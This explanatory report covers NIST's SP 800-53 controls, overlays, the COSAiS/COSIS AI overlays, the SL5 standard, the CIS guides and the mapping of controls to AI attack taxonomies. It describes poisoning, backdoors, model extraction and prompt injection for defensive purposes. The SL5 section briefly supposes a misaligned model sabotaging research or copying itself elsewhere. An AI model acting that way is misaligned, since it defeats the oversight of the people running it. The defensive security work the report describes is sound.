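# AI overlays for security control catalogues, and whether they cover harms without an attacker

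## Security controls, catalogues and overlays

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation uses to protect a computer system and that an assessor can check. Examples include password rules, locked server rooms, logs of who opened which file, and yearly training courses. An organisation can devise its own controls or choose them from a control catalogue, a numbered list that someone else writes and keeps up to date. US federal agencies must use the catalogue in Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Many other organisations use it by choice.

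Since 2025 NIST has been adapting this catalogue to AI through a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay changes a selection of controls to suit one kind of system, so it is hard to understand without knowing how organisations select controls.

### One control taken apart

AC-6, Least Privilege, is the sixth control in the Access Control family of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It limits everyone's access to what their job needs. Its entry has several parts, in a layout used throughout the catalogue.

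The statement is the binding part of a control. For AC-6, it is a single sentence that requires an organisation to allow users only the access they need for their assigned tasks. It also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so a program that works for a payroll clerk falls under the same limit as the clerk. The statement does not specify a method, so one organisation may enforce the limit with job roles in a staff directory and another with separate machines.

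The discussion below the statement is guidance. In the discussion for AC-6, NIST advises organisations to create extra accounts and roles where necessary to keep privileges narrow, and to apply the principle when developing a system as well as when running it. A list of related controls follows. AC-6 has twelve, including AC-5, Separation of Duties, which divides sensitive work between people so that one person acting alone has less chance to abuse it.

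AC-6 has ten control enhancements, numbered AC-6(1) to AC-6(10). The numbering does not indicate strength or importance. An enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and an organisation that selects one must also implement the base control. For example, AC-6(5) requires the organisation to restrict administrator accounts to particular people or roles, and AC-6(9) requires it to log the use of privileged functions.

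Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. The statement of AC-6 has none, but six of its enhancements do. Under AC-6(7), for example, the organisation reviews users' privileges and fills in which users to cover and how often. The values it chooses become part of the control.

The protection a control provides can depend heavily on a value the organisation fills in. AC-6(8) stops software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, because software with higher privileges can indirectly give them to that person. The organisation decides which software this covers. The value in FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the requirements of the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is "any software except software explicitly documented". An organisation that named only one accounting package would also have implemented AC-6(8),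 but would have much less protection.

### The catalogue as a whole

NIST first published SP 800-53 in 2005. The current edition, Revision 5, dates from September 2020, when NIST merged its security and privacy controls into one list. The list has 20 families with two-letter codes, such as Access Control (AC), Incident Response (IR), Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) and Supply Chain Risk Management (SR). It covers a wide range partly because NIST intends the catalogue to protect against human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks.

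Published counts of the controls in NIST SP 800-53 vary, but all exceed 1,000. Secureframe's *What are the NIST 800-53 Baselines?*, a compliance vendor's page, gives "over one thousand". ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800‑53 R5 Control Families*, also a vendor page, lists 1,189, including withdrawn controls, which keep their numbers because NIST never reuses them. Totals of this size also count every enhancement separately, so AC-6 alone contributes eleven.

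NIST released the current version, 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity (NIST, 2025). Most of the changes concern how developers test software updates and patches, how organisations deploy them, and how to confirm that they are genuine. NIST did not change the baselines, which are described in the next part.

Federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 catalogue, including for systems that contractors run for them. This requirement comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a circular from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees the agencies. An agency must implement a minimum set of controls, far fewer than the catalogue contains. National security systems have separate rules. The catalogue is optional for state and local governments and private firms.

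### From the catalogue to a running system

A list of 1,000 entries is too long to choose from without a procedure. NIST's procedure is the Risk Management Framework, which federal agencies must follow. After preparing, an organisation categorises its system, selects controls, implements them, assesses them, authorises the system to operate, and monitors it from then on.

To categorise a system, the organisation uses a federal standard called FIPS 199. As NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, sets out the method, the organisation considers what would follow from the loss of each of three properties:

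- confidentiality, meaning that only people entitled to the information can see it;
- integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it;
- availability, meaning that people can get at it when they need it.

It rates each loss low, moderate or high according to the harm that could result, whether to the organisation, to individuals or to the nation. The system then takes the highest of the three ratings, a rule with the name "high water mark":

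impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Suppose an agency keeps benefit claims on a system. A leak or a falsified record would do moderate harm, while an outage would do little. The system is therefore rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and its overall impact level is the highest of these, moderate. NIST justifies using the highest rating by saying that the three properties depend on one another, so a breach of one usually affects the rest.

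The impact level determines the baseline, which is the starting set of controls. SP 800-53B has a security baseline for each level. AC-6 is absent from the low baseline and present in the other two. At the moderate level it comes with several enhancements, including AC-6(1), AC-6(2) and AC-6(5). AC-6(3), which limits the use of privileged commands over a network, joins only at the high level, and AC-6(4) is in no baseline at all. (NIST also lets an organisation build its own selection from its requirements, without a baseline.)

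Each baseline assumes a typical networked, general-purpose system with many users and information that stays useful for days or weeks. It also assumes that the system's owner has the money and staff to implement the controls. NIST lists circumstances that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are capable intruders who keep at a target over a long period. An organisation that faces either threat will probably need more controls than its baseline contains.

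The baseline is only a starting point, which the organisation then tailors. SP 800-53B describes six tailoring operations, though it does not rule out others. The examples here are illustrations, and the small office example comes from NIST.

| Tailoring operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Designate common controls, which several systems inherit | One team guards the data centre, and every system in the building inherits that control |
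| Apply scoping considerations, to remove controls that do not fit | A system without wireless connections drops the controls on wireless access |
| Select compensating controls, as substitutes | An office too small to separate duties audits its staff more often |
| Assign parameter values | Under AC-6(7), the agency reviews administrators' privileges every 90 days |
| Supplement the baseline | The agency adds AC-6(4), which keeps processing in separate domains |
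| Specify implementation details | The security plan lists the database tables that each role may change under AC-6 |

Scoping can undo some of the effect of the high water mark. The benefits system is moderate-impact overall, but its availability impact is low. CP-2(1), a contingency-planning enhancement, supports only availability and is in the moderate baseline but not the low one. The agency may therefore leave it out if a risk assessment supports the decision.

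An organisation has to account for every control in the baseline, record its reasons for removing any, and have the responsible officials approve the resulting plan. It may not remove a control merely because it is inconvenient, and it must keep any control that the law requires.

Once an organisation has implemented its controls, assessors check whether they work. NIST defines an effective control as one that is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome in meeting the security requirements. Assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one by one. SP 800-53B also describes judging them in groups that serve a common purpose, such as secure remote login, because the overall protection may still work if one control fails.

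An authorising official then decides whether the system may operate. By approving it, the official accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. The organisation keeps monitoring for as long as the system runs, because both the system and the threats to it change.

### What an overlay is

SP 800-53B leaves much of tailoring to the organisation's judgement. HITRUST complains in *Step 2 Specify Controls* that NIST's process is "neither prescriptive nor managed" and does little to ensure that organisations tailor consistently, or at all. HITRUST is not a neutral critic, since it maintains its own control framework, but its point about consistency seems fair. Two agencies with near-identical systems can follow every step above and finish with different controls, each with a documented rationale.

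An overlay is a published, reusable set of tailoring decisions for one technology, sector or use, which lets a group of organisations do much of this work once and share it. NIST's *Overlay Overview* defines the term slightly more widely. Under its definition, an overlay can set out its controls and enhancements in full, with supporting material such as parameter values, and may be derived by tailoring a baseline or without reference to any baseline. Overlays developed without a baseline tend to cover very specific circumstances, such as the protection of classified information. An overlay can also be partial. NIST's overlay for industrial control systems, in SP 800-82, has a full set of controls, while others contain just a few that supplement a baseline.

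An overlay can add, remove or modify controls, set parameter values that suit the whole group it covers, and explain how a control applies to an unfamiliar technology. An overlay for hospital devices, for example, could set the interval for reviewing privileges under AC-6(7) and explain what a "user" is when six nurses share one monitor. NIST's SP 800-53B includes a sample outline with places for the kinds of system and environment the overlay is for, a test for whether it applies to a particular system, any threats that the baseline assumptions miss, and the reasons for selecting or rejecting particular controls. Every part of the outline is optional, and overlays can differ a good deal in how much they justify.

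Baselines group systems by impact level, so a payroll office and a water company whose systems have the same rating start from the same controls. Overlays group them by kind, or by who uses them and where. An organisation can take the baseline for a system's impact level and then apply the overlay for its technology.

An overlay is meant for a community to reuse, which distinguishes it from one organisation's own tailoring, even when that tailoring covers many systems and runs to a long document. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) builds on SP 800-53 controls but was written for that department. NIST considers overlays unsuitable for an individual system, where ordinary tailoring is enough, and an organisation that adopts an overlay may still have to tailor it to its own circumstances.

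The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, rather than controls. One outcome is that access permissions follow the principle of least privilege. The organisation chooses how to achieve it, and could use AC-6 and its enhancements. NIST mentions the Framework as one of several processes within which an organisation can select its controls.

NIST designed the Risk Management Framework to be technology neutral, so that organisations could apply it to any kind of information system without modification. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives largely practical reasons for extending it to AI: AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure, and many organisations already have routines for planning and assessing SP 800-53 controls. But the procedure is harder to apply to AI, because a model learns its behaviour from data and there may be no written rule for an organisation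 to specify or an assessor to inspect. A system can also do harm while its security is intact. For example, a model that screens job applications can unfairly reject good candidates even though every record is confidential, unaltered and available.

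## How AI overlays are built

NIST started COSAiS in response to feedback at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. On 14 August 2025 it released a concept paper and opened a Slack channel where anyone interested could comment on the plans. In its announcement, NIST (2025) listed five use cases for the overlays:

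- generative AI, which creates text, images or other content in response to a user's prompts, and includes large language models (LLMs);
- predictive AI, which learns from past data to forecast outcomes, for example whether a borrower will repay;
- single AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited human supervision;
- multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together;
- AI development, for organisations that build models themselves.

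Each use case covers several arrangements. For generative AI, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) distinguishes an LLM on the organisation's own machines from one that a supplier hosts. It also covers models that look up information in the organisation's own files, on the web, or in both before they answer. These differences affect which controls an organisation needs, since a model that reads web pages takes in text that strangers wrote.

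For the developer overlay, NIST plans instead to start from two of its existing documents for AI developers and link SP 800-53 controls to them. One covers secure software development, and the other, still a draft, covers managing misuse of powerful models.

### Volumes, dates and a change of name

NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the series for a workshop that January. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and four further volumes will contain the overlays: 8605A for predictive AI, 8605B for generative AI, 8605C for developers and 8605D for agents working alone or together. The outline has sample entries only for predictive AI, and organisations that run AI agents still have none.

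The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for NISTIR 8605 and 8605A to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. Neither draft appears to have come out. As of 2 December 2026, the project's status page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the concept paper and the outline but nothing later. NIST planned to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources.

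The status page has a new title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On 20 October NIST renamed COSAiS to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It left its earlier documents unchanged and kept the same five use cases, so the new name also covers models such as one that predicts when a pump will need repair.

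### From a list of attacks to a list of controls

NIST's method for developing the overlays is to map attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls, identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and then tailor the controls for each use case.

The attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025), a taxonomy that NIST completed in March 2025. It gives each kind of attack a code and describes possible mitigations. The publications page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) project listed this taxonomy as the only directly related NIST publication.

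Pillitteri and Vassilev showed what the mapping might look like for model poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly, favours some groups or hides a back door. They listed eleven controls that might help and marked the list as unfinished. For example, AC-06, Least Privilege, limits who can alter the model. CM-03, Configuration Change Control, requires approval for changes, and SI-07, which covers software and information integrity, can reveal unapproved ones. Each match is a judgement that a control would help and doesn't measure how much.

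NIST then compares the list with the moderate baseline. An organisation that has implemented the baseline does not need to reselect the controls that appear in both. The overlay can still include them, because a control that works for a payroll database may need explaining before anyone can apply it to an AI model.

In the tailoring step, NIST can recommend values for a control's blanks, change its wording, or add to its discussion. The template for an entry also has room for related controls that SP 800-53 lacks and for references to help with implementation. Additions to the discussion are not binding, so it matters where NIST puts new material.

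NIST's earlier method had four steps. Pillitteri and Vassilev started with a use case and assessed its risks from the threats, vulnerabilities, and likelihood and impact of an attack. They then selected and tailored controls. Finally, in a gap analysis, they compared these with the organisation's existing controls to find which AI-specific risks the existing controls failed to address. The January method has no separate step for likelihood or impact, so a common attack and a rare one can both lead to a control, and an organisation has to set priorities through its own risk process.

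### What the method takes for granted

NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a cybersecurity programme, with policies, procedures and a way to select and assess controls. This keeps the overlays short, because they do not have to repeat advice on passwords or staff training. A small company that uses an AI tool but has no such programme would have to build one first, and the overlay alone would leave much of its system unprotected.

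The method also assumes a moderate-impact system with the moderate baseline fully in place. An organisation with a low-impact system cannot treat AC-06 as already present, because the low baseline omits it. The high baseline adds further controls, and the method provides no AI guidance for controls that matter only at that level. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption and asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has.

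NIST may include an enhancement in the overlay without its base control, assuming that the underlying IT system supplies the base control. For example, the outline includes SC-05(03), which deals with detecting denial-of-service attacks, and relies on the organisation's IT services for the basic protection. If another company hosts the model, the organisation has to find out whether that company provides this protection.

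NIST's outline divides an AI system's life into training, deployment and maintenance. Decommissioning is not one of the stages, although Pillitteri and Vassilev had listed it as a subject that needed guidance. A retired model may still hold sensitive information from its training data, so someone has to decide who keeps the model's files and who deletes them.

Using an attack taxonomy as the source has the widest effect. NIST includes a control in the overlay because it helps against a listed attack, so no control is selected specifically for harms that arise without an attack. A control selected for another reason may still provide some protection against those harms.

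### Two entries read field by field

The outline has eleven worked entries, all with the same fields. Two of them, AC-06 (AC-6 in SP 800-53) and RA-05, show how much an entry can add to a control the organisation already has.

| Field | AC-06, Least Privilege | RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | Continuous |
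| Assumption | Access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation-wide arrangements | Scanning can build on existing processes and tools |
| Control text | No change | No change |
| Parameters | None | When to scan |
| Discussion | Which people, programs and models need limited access | Which parts of an AI system need scanning |
| Attack codes | NISTAML.011, NISTAML.013 | NISTAML.024, NISTAML.026 |

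For AC-06, the AI-specific guidance is all in the discussion. NIST advises organisations to identify the smallest set of access rights that users, services, models and pipelines need for their tasks. A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains or runs a model. NIST also advises organisations to consider separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the agents that monitor it. Each account should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

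NIST's two example uses are screening job applicants and predicting when machines will fail. For the second, suppose a factory trains a model on sensor readings. The training pipeline needs the archive of past readings, and the service that makes daily predictions needs today's readings and the finished model. If both run under one account, an intruder who takes over the prediction service can also alter the archive and so corrupt the next version of the model. Separate accounts would block this route.

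The control text already covers programs that act for users, so the advice is a reasonable reading of AC-06. But the text does not require separate identities. A factory that kept the shared account could argue that the account had only the rights its combined tasks needed, and an assessor might agree.

The last field for AC-06 lists two attack codes without names or explanations, so a reader has to look them up in the taxonomy. NIST also doesn't explain how least privilege would stop those attacks.

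RA-05 is the only one of the eleven entries in which NIST fills in a blank that SP 800-53 leaves to the organisation, in this case how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST recommends scanning when the system is first deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from a risk assessment. Tying scans to model changes is a useful addition, since a firm may retrain its model between quarterly scans. The organisation must still choose the intervals and decide which changes count as "significant".

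In the discussion for RA-05, NIST says that predictive AI has parts that ordinary scanning may miss, such as machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files. It asks organisations to consider how to adapt their tools to these parts. It does not specify what a scanner should look for inside a model file, where organisations would probably need the most help.

### The eleven entries together

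NIST describes its selection as incomplete and illustrative, so the proportions in the finished overlay could differ. All eleven entries add to the discussion.

| Entry | In the moderate baseline | Main subject of the added discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Separate, limited identities for parts of the AI system |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Recording model designs, libraries and data pipelines |
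| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Effects of small changes on a model's behaviour |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | AI components that existing tools may miss |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Tracking weaknesses in models, data and tools |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Standards for a model to meet before deployment |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Lessons from earlier AI deployments |
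| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring | No | Harmful inputs, uncontrolled queries and runaway updates |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Extraction of training data or details of the model |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | System commands hidden in data given to the model |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Attempts to corrupt, mislead or copy the model |

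Six of the eleven lie outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had implemented only that baseline would have to add six enhancements to adopt these entries. All six were already in SP 800-53, where their requirements are written for systems in general.

NIST leaves the control text unchanged in all eleven entries. It adds discussion to each one, and RA-05 also has a recommended parameter. After the summary table, NIST lists 48 more controls and enhancements that it may include, without any tailoring. They range from penetration testing to automatic voltage controls, and several concern personal data. NIST has also asked reviewers to identify gaps that would require new controls outside SP 800-53.

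### An overlay against state attackers

NIST is writing for a typical organisation with a moderate-impact system, whereas *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the threat of the world's most capable attackers. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and came out as a paper in May. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, on protecting AI models. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that produced the draft with input from security staff at AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

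The draft's threat model describes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research. It needs to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. It also needs to protect its research, its software, and the data that go into and come out of its models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat, but leave controls specific to it for later revisions.

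The overlay is based on SP 800-53 for three reasons: high-security organisations commonly use the catalogue, organisations already using it could adopt the overlay easily, and the format separates new material from existing material. The overlay keeps NIST's text and discussion unchanged, then adds parameter values and supplemental guidance under separate headings.

Parameter values can be much stricter than those NIST sets in RA-05. AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement, lets an organisation choose the rules for how information moves. Thiergart and colleagues require all data from outside to wait in an isolated staging area and pass a screening before entering internal systems. Data that fail go into quarantine. PE-3(8) requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at places the organisation chooses, and Thiergart and colleagues specify every entrance to and exit from the secure zones.

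Some of the strictest rules are in the supplemental guidance instead. The draft describes protected areas of the network called Weight Enclaves, where systems can work directly with the most sensitive models. CM-7(5) requires an organisation to block any software it has not approved. In their guidance for this control, Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves and require all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. Researchers can run less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

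This first version covers only measures with long lead times. The Task Force wants a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company cannot build a shielded data centre or persuade a chip manufacturer to redesign its hardware in that time. AI chips, for example, need to protect a model even after an attacker has taken over the computer that hosts them. Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial chips fall short of this. Companies need to raise such requirements while manufacturers are still designing the chips. Controls that an organisation can introduce in a few weeks can wait for a later version.

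As a result, the draft is partial, and a company that implemented all of it would still lack many necessary controls. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, a demanding US Defense Department standard, whereas COSAiS builds on the moderate baseline.

The catalogue also lacked some of the requirements needed for SL5. A separate chapter sets out building requirements that it describes as having no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. They draw on US intelligence standards for rooms that hold classified material, and cover continuous walls, floors and ceilings; shielding against stray electromagnetic signals; and a ban on windows except where safety codes require them. Keeping these requirements outside the overlay shows that they are new.

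A requirement can be detailed without being achievable. The rule for AC-4 depends on screening that recognises data an attacker has designed to corrupt or mislead a model. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They still require isolation and further research, and ask for better ideas.

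### The CIS companion guides

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, has its own prioritised list of defensive measures, the CIS Critical Security Controls. In April 2026 it released three guides to applying the controls to AI, written with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence. CIS describes the work as reading each existing control with AI in mind and recording where the usual assumptions fail. It did not want to introduce a new framework.

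CIS divides the subject by technical layer. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers the model and the text that goes in and out of it. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers systems that use a model to plan and act. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* covers a common protocol through which AI systems find and use outside tools and data.

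One system can need all three guides. For example, an assistant might read a customer's email and change the delivery address in a database. The LLM guide would apply to cleaning the email before the model reads it, the agent guide to limiting what the assistant may plan, and the MCP guide to checking the database request and recording the change. NIST would put this assistant mainly in its volume on agents, though it lets organisations combine overlays.

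CIS acknowledges that it wrote its controls before companies used generative AI widely. It says many of its measures, such as keeping an inventory and managing accounts, map directly to AI. Other areas need explicit controls, including approval of changes to prompts and the means to contain an AI system that behaves unexpectedly. The agent guide also distinguishes areas where traditional controls still apply from those where an organisation must consider new patterns.

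CIS says the three guides together provide full coverage without duplication or gaps. It has an interest in the guides as their publisher, and so do the other contributors. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026), published on Astrix's own site, says Astrix was the principal author of the LLM and agent guides. Astrix also sells products for securing agents. This does not make the advice wrong, but an independent test would be better evidence of coverage. On 27 July 2026, CIS (2026) turned the guidance into a spreadsheet that organisations can use to assign measures to owners and track their progress.

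### Outcomes instead of controls: the Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a parallel project that sets priorities among security outcomes and lets organisations choose their own controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework groups its outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

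According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the Profile gives AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome, under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers attacks that use AI. COSAiS deals only with protecting AI systems, so the Profile would be more useful to a company worried about AI-written phishing emails.

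Least privilege is both an outcome in the Framework and a control in SP 800-53, so it illustrates how the Profile differs from an overlay. The Profile can help an organisation decide how urgent the outcome is for its AI systems and what to consider. An overlay names AC-06 as the control and describes how to apply it to a training pipeline. An organisation could use the Profile to set its priorities and the overlay to implement them. Because the Profile is flexible, two organisations can pursue the same outcome with very different controls, which makes their results harder to compare.

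The Profile is also unfinished. NIST took comments on the Initial Preliminary Draft, dated 16 December 2025, until 30 January 2026, and planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. NIST (2026) proposed changes in response to the comments for a working session on 28 April, and two more sessions followed in May. As of 14 November 2026, the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft.

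### Can old controls carry new requirements?

NIST bases its case for using SP 800-53 partly on familiarity and shared infrastructure. Pillitteri and Vassilev also expect the controls for AI to resemble those for other software, and note that organisations can reuse SP 800-53A, NIST's guidelines for assessing controls.

The point about familiarity is persuasive. The factory's training pipeline is a program with an account, which staff can limit as they already limit other accounts. A new AI catalogue would have to repeat much of SP 800-53, and staff would need to work out how the two fit together. Thiergart and colleagues also found the format useful against a far stronger attacker.

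Shared infrastructure is a stronger reason for some controls than for others. Model weights on a server are files, so ordinary access control can prevent their theft. But an attacker may also learn about a model by asking it questions that any customer could ask. NIST recognises this in its entry for SC-07(10), which concerns information that leaks through normal use of the application. Protecting the server does little against such questions, so the organisation also has to test and monitor the model.

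*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) finds that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standards on managing information security and AI, have no specific controls for MCP-style protocols, for verifying agents' identities and permissions, or for monitoring their tool use in real time. It calls for new controls to fill these gaps. It also criticises NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to trustworthy AI, for not addressing the security of these systems. SP 800-53 is far more detailed than any of these documents, so the criticism applies to it only in part. For instance, AC-06 already applies to an agent's account, even though its text never mentions agents.

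A US Defense Department guide from July 2025 is closer to COSAiS in design. It takes threats from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI maintained by the research organisation MITRE, and matches them to the security controls for national security systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that the guide's controls address many infrastructure problems, such as stolen service accounts and badly configured software containers. It also finds a systematic gap in the threat list, which centres on older machine learning attacks and misses those specific to LLM agents. If an attack is not on the list, nobody selects a control for it, even if the catalogue contains one that would help. COSAiS depends on its taxonomy in the same way.

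A further objection is that nearly all the new material in NIST's eleven entries is in the discussion, which is guidance. NIST writes under SA-15(01), for example, that it does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their quality metrics. That is close to a rule, and a sensible one, but it is not in the control text, and neither is the suggestion of separate identities under AC-06. An organisation could ignore both and still claim to have implemented the controls.

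This weakens the argument about assessment. Assessors can reuse their existing procedures because the control text is unchanged, but those procedures include no specific check for advice that appears only in the new discussion. A careful assessor may use the discussion to interpret a broad requirement, which could work well with AC-06. Another may apply the text literally and pass the shared account. Pillitteri and Vassilev wanted guidance that organisations could assess consistently, and this arrangement makes that harder.

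NIST has reasons to be cautious about the wording. A fixed rule can become outdated as AI changes, and one that suits a factory may not suit a hospital. Every change to the control text would also make the assessment procedures harder to reuse. And because the overlays are voluntary, even a firm rule would bind only organisations that adopted it or had to follow it under a contract or policy.

These reasons justify leaving some advice in the discussion, but they are weaker for recommendations that NIST would want every adopter to follow. For those, the overlay format already lets NIST fill in a parameter, change the control text or propose a new control. For example, NIST could add a sentence to AC-06 requiring separate identities for the programs that train a model and those that run it. An assessor could then ask to see the list of accounts.

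## How controls are matched to threats, and what a match shows

NIST's sample entry for AC-06, Least Privilege, ends with two codes, NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, which are the only part of the entry that connects the control to particular attacks. A table of such connections is called a mapping, and it lists the controls that its authors believe reduce each threat. Before relying on a mapping, an organisation needs to know what the codes stand for, how the authors decided on each match, and how much a match shows about the organisation's own system.

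### Two lists of attacks

NIST's codes come from its taxonomy of attacks on AI, which sorts them mainly by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes a model too unreliable to use. An attack on integrity makes it give wrong answers that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which someone bypasses a model's restrictions to get harmful output. The digits in the codes largely follow this grouping, with most availability attacks under NISTAML.01 and most integrity attacks under NISTAML.02.

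The entries for AC-06 and RA-05 (vulnerability scanning) use four codes between them. All four concern poisoning, which means corrupting a model or the data it learns from. The examples below use the factory whose model predicts when machines will fail.

| Code | Entry | Attack | What it could look like at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.011 | AC-06 | Model poisoning, against availability | Someone alters the finished model so that all its predictions are worthless |
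| NISTAML.013 | AC-06 | Data poisoning, against availability | Someone fills the archive with false readings, and the next version of the model is useless |
| NISTAML.024 | RA-05 | Targeted poisoning | Someone plants a few readings so that the model misses failures in one pump |
| NISTAML.026 | RA-05 | Model poisoning, against integrity | Someone alters the model so that it gives wrong answers in cases they choose |

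A missing code is poor evidence that a control does not help. For model poisoning, AC-06 (least privilege) has the availability code but lacks the integrity code, while RA-05 has the reverse. Least privilege limits who can alter the model, whatever their aim, so AC-06 should help in both cases. NIST describes its outline as incomplete, which may fully explain the missing codes.

MITRE compiles ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) from real attacks and from demonstrations by researchers and red teams, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version of ATLAS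 with 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact.

ATLAS gives each technique a code, such as AML.T0020 for Poison Training Data. Three more digits mark a narrower version. AML.T0010 is a supply chain compromise, and AML.T0010.003 is one that arrives through a model. A technique can serve several tactics. AML.T0020 comes under both resource development, when an attacker prepares poisoned data in advance, and persistence, when an attacker wants to keep access to the system.

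The two lists do not line up row by row, because NIST sorts attacks by their result and MITRE by the attacker's actions. If someone plants false readings in the factory's archive, the ATLAS code is AML.T0020 whether the readings spoil every prediction or only those for one pump. NIST has a different code for each result. Two teams that start from different lists could therefore match controls sensibly and still produce tables that are hard to compare.

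### SAFE-AI step by step

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI at MITRE, before NIST announced COSAiS, to help organisations choose and assess SP 800-53 controls for AI. SAFE-AI adds to three steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them) and leaves the others largely unchanged, so that assessors can keep their usual procedures. It covers only security and does not treat fairness or reliability as goals in themselves.

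The core of SAFE-AI is a table of 40 threats. The row for "loss of models" shows how it works.

The row covers the threat that someone maliciously destroys or corrupts a model. Kressel and colleagues relate this threat to the ATLAS technique AML.T0031, Erode ML Model Integrity.

The "Concern" paragraph explains why the threat matters for AI and how an attacker might carry it out, for instance through unpatched software or weak access rules. The main remedy is to control access, especially write access to the model.

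Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements and require an organisation to address each risk in at least one of them. They list controls for each element.

| System element | What it includes | Controls for loss of models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Network, computers and storage | AC-03, AC-06, CM-07, SC-37 |
| AI platform | Operating system, applications and AI software | AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AU-02, CM-05 |
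| AI model | The program and algorithms that turn input into output | AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AU-02, AU-03, CM-05, CM-07, SC-24, SI-20 |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning | AC-06 |

AC-06 appears in all four cells because it can require different work in each. The factory would have to decide who can log in to the server, who can run the training software, who can overwrite the model, and who can edit the archive of readings. Four entries are more useful than one because a team could easily secure the server and forget the archive.

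**Residual risk.** The controls in this row do little against an insider who already has permission to change the model, and corruption could go unnoticed. Kressel and colleagues refer the reader to a separate row on insiders for further controls. Their estimates of residual risk, which they give without figures, differ a good deal between threats. They expect little risk to remain from attacks on the power supply if an organisation plans properly. They see a limit to what controls can do about prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, because the text can come from any source the organisation does not control.

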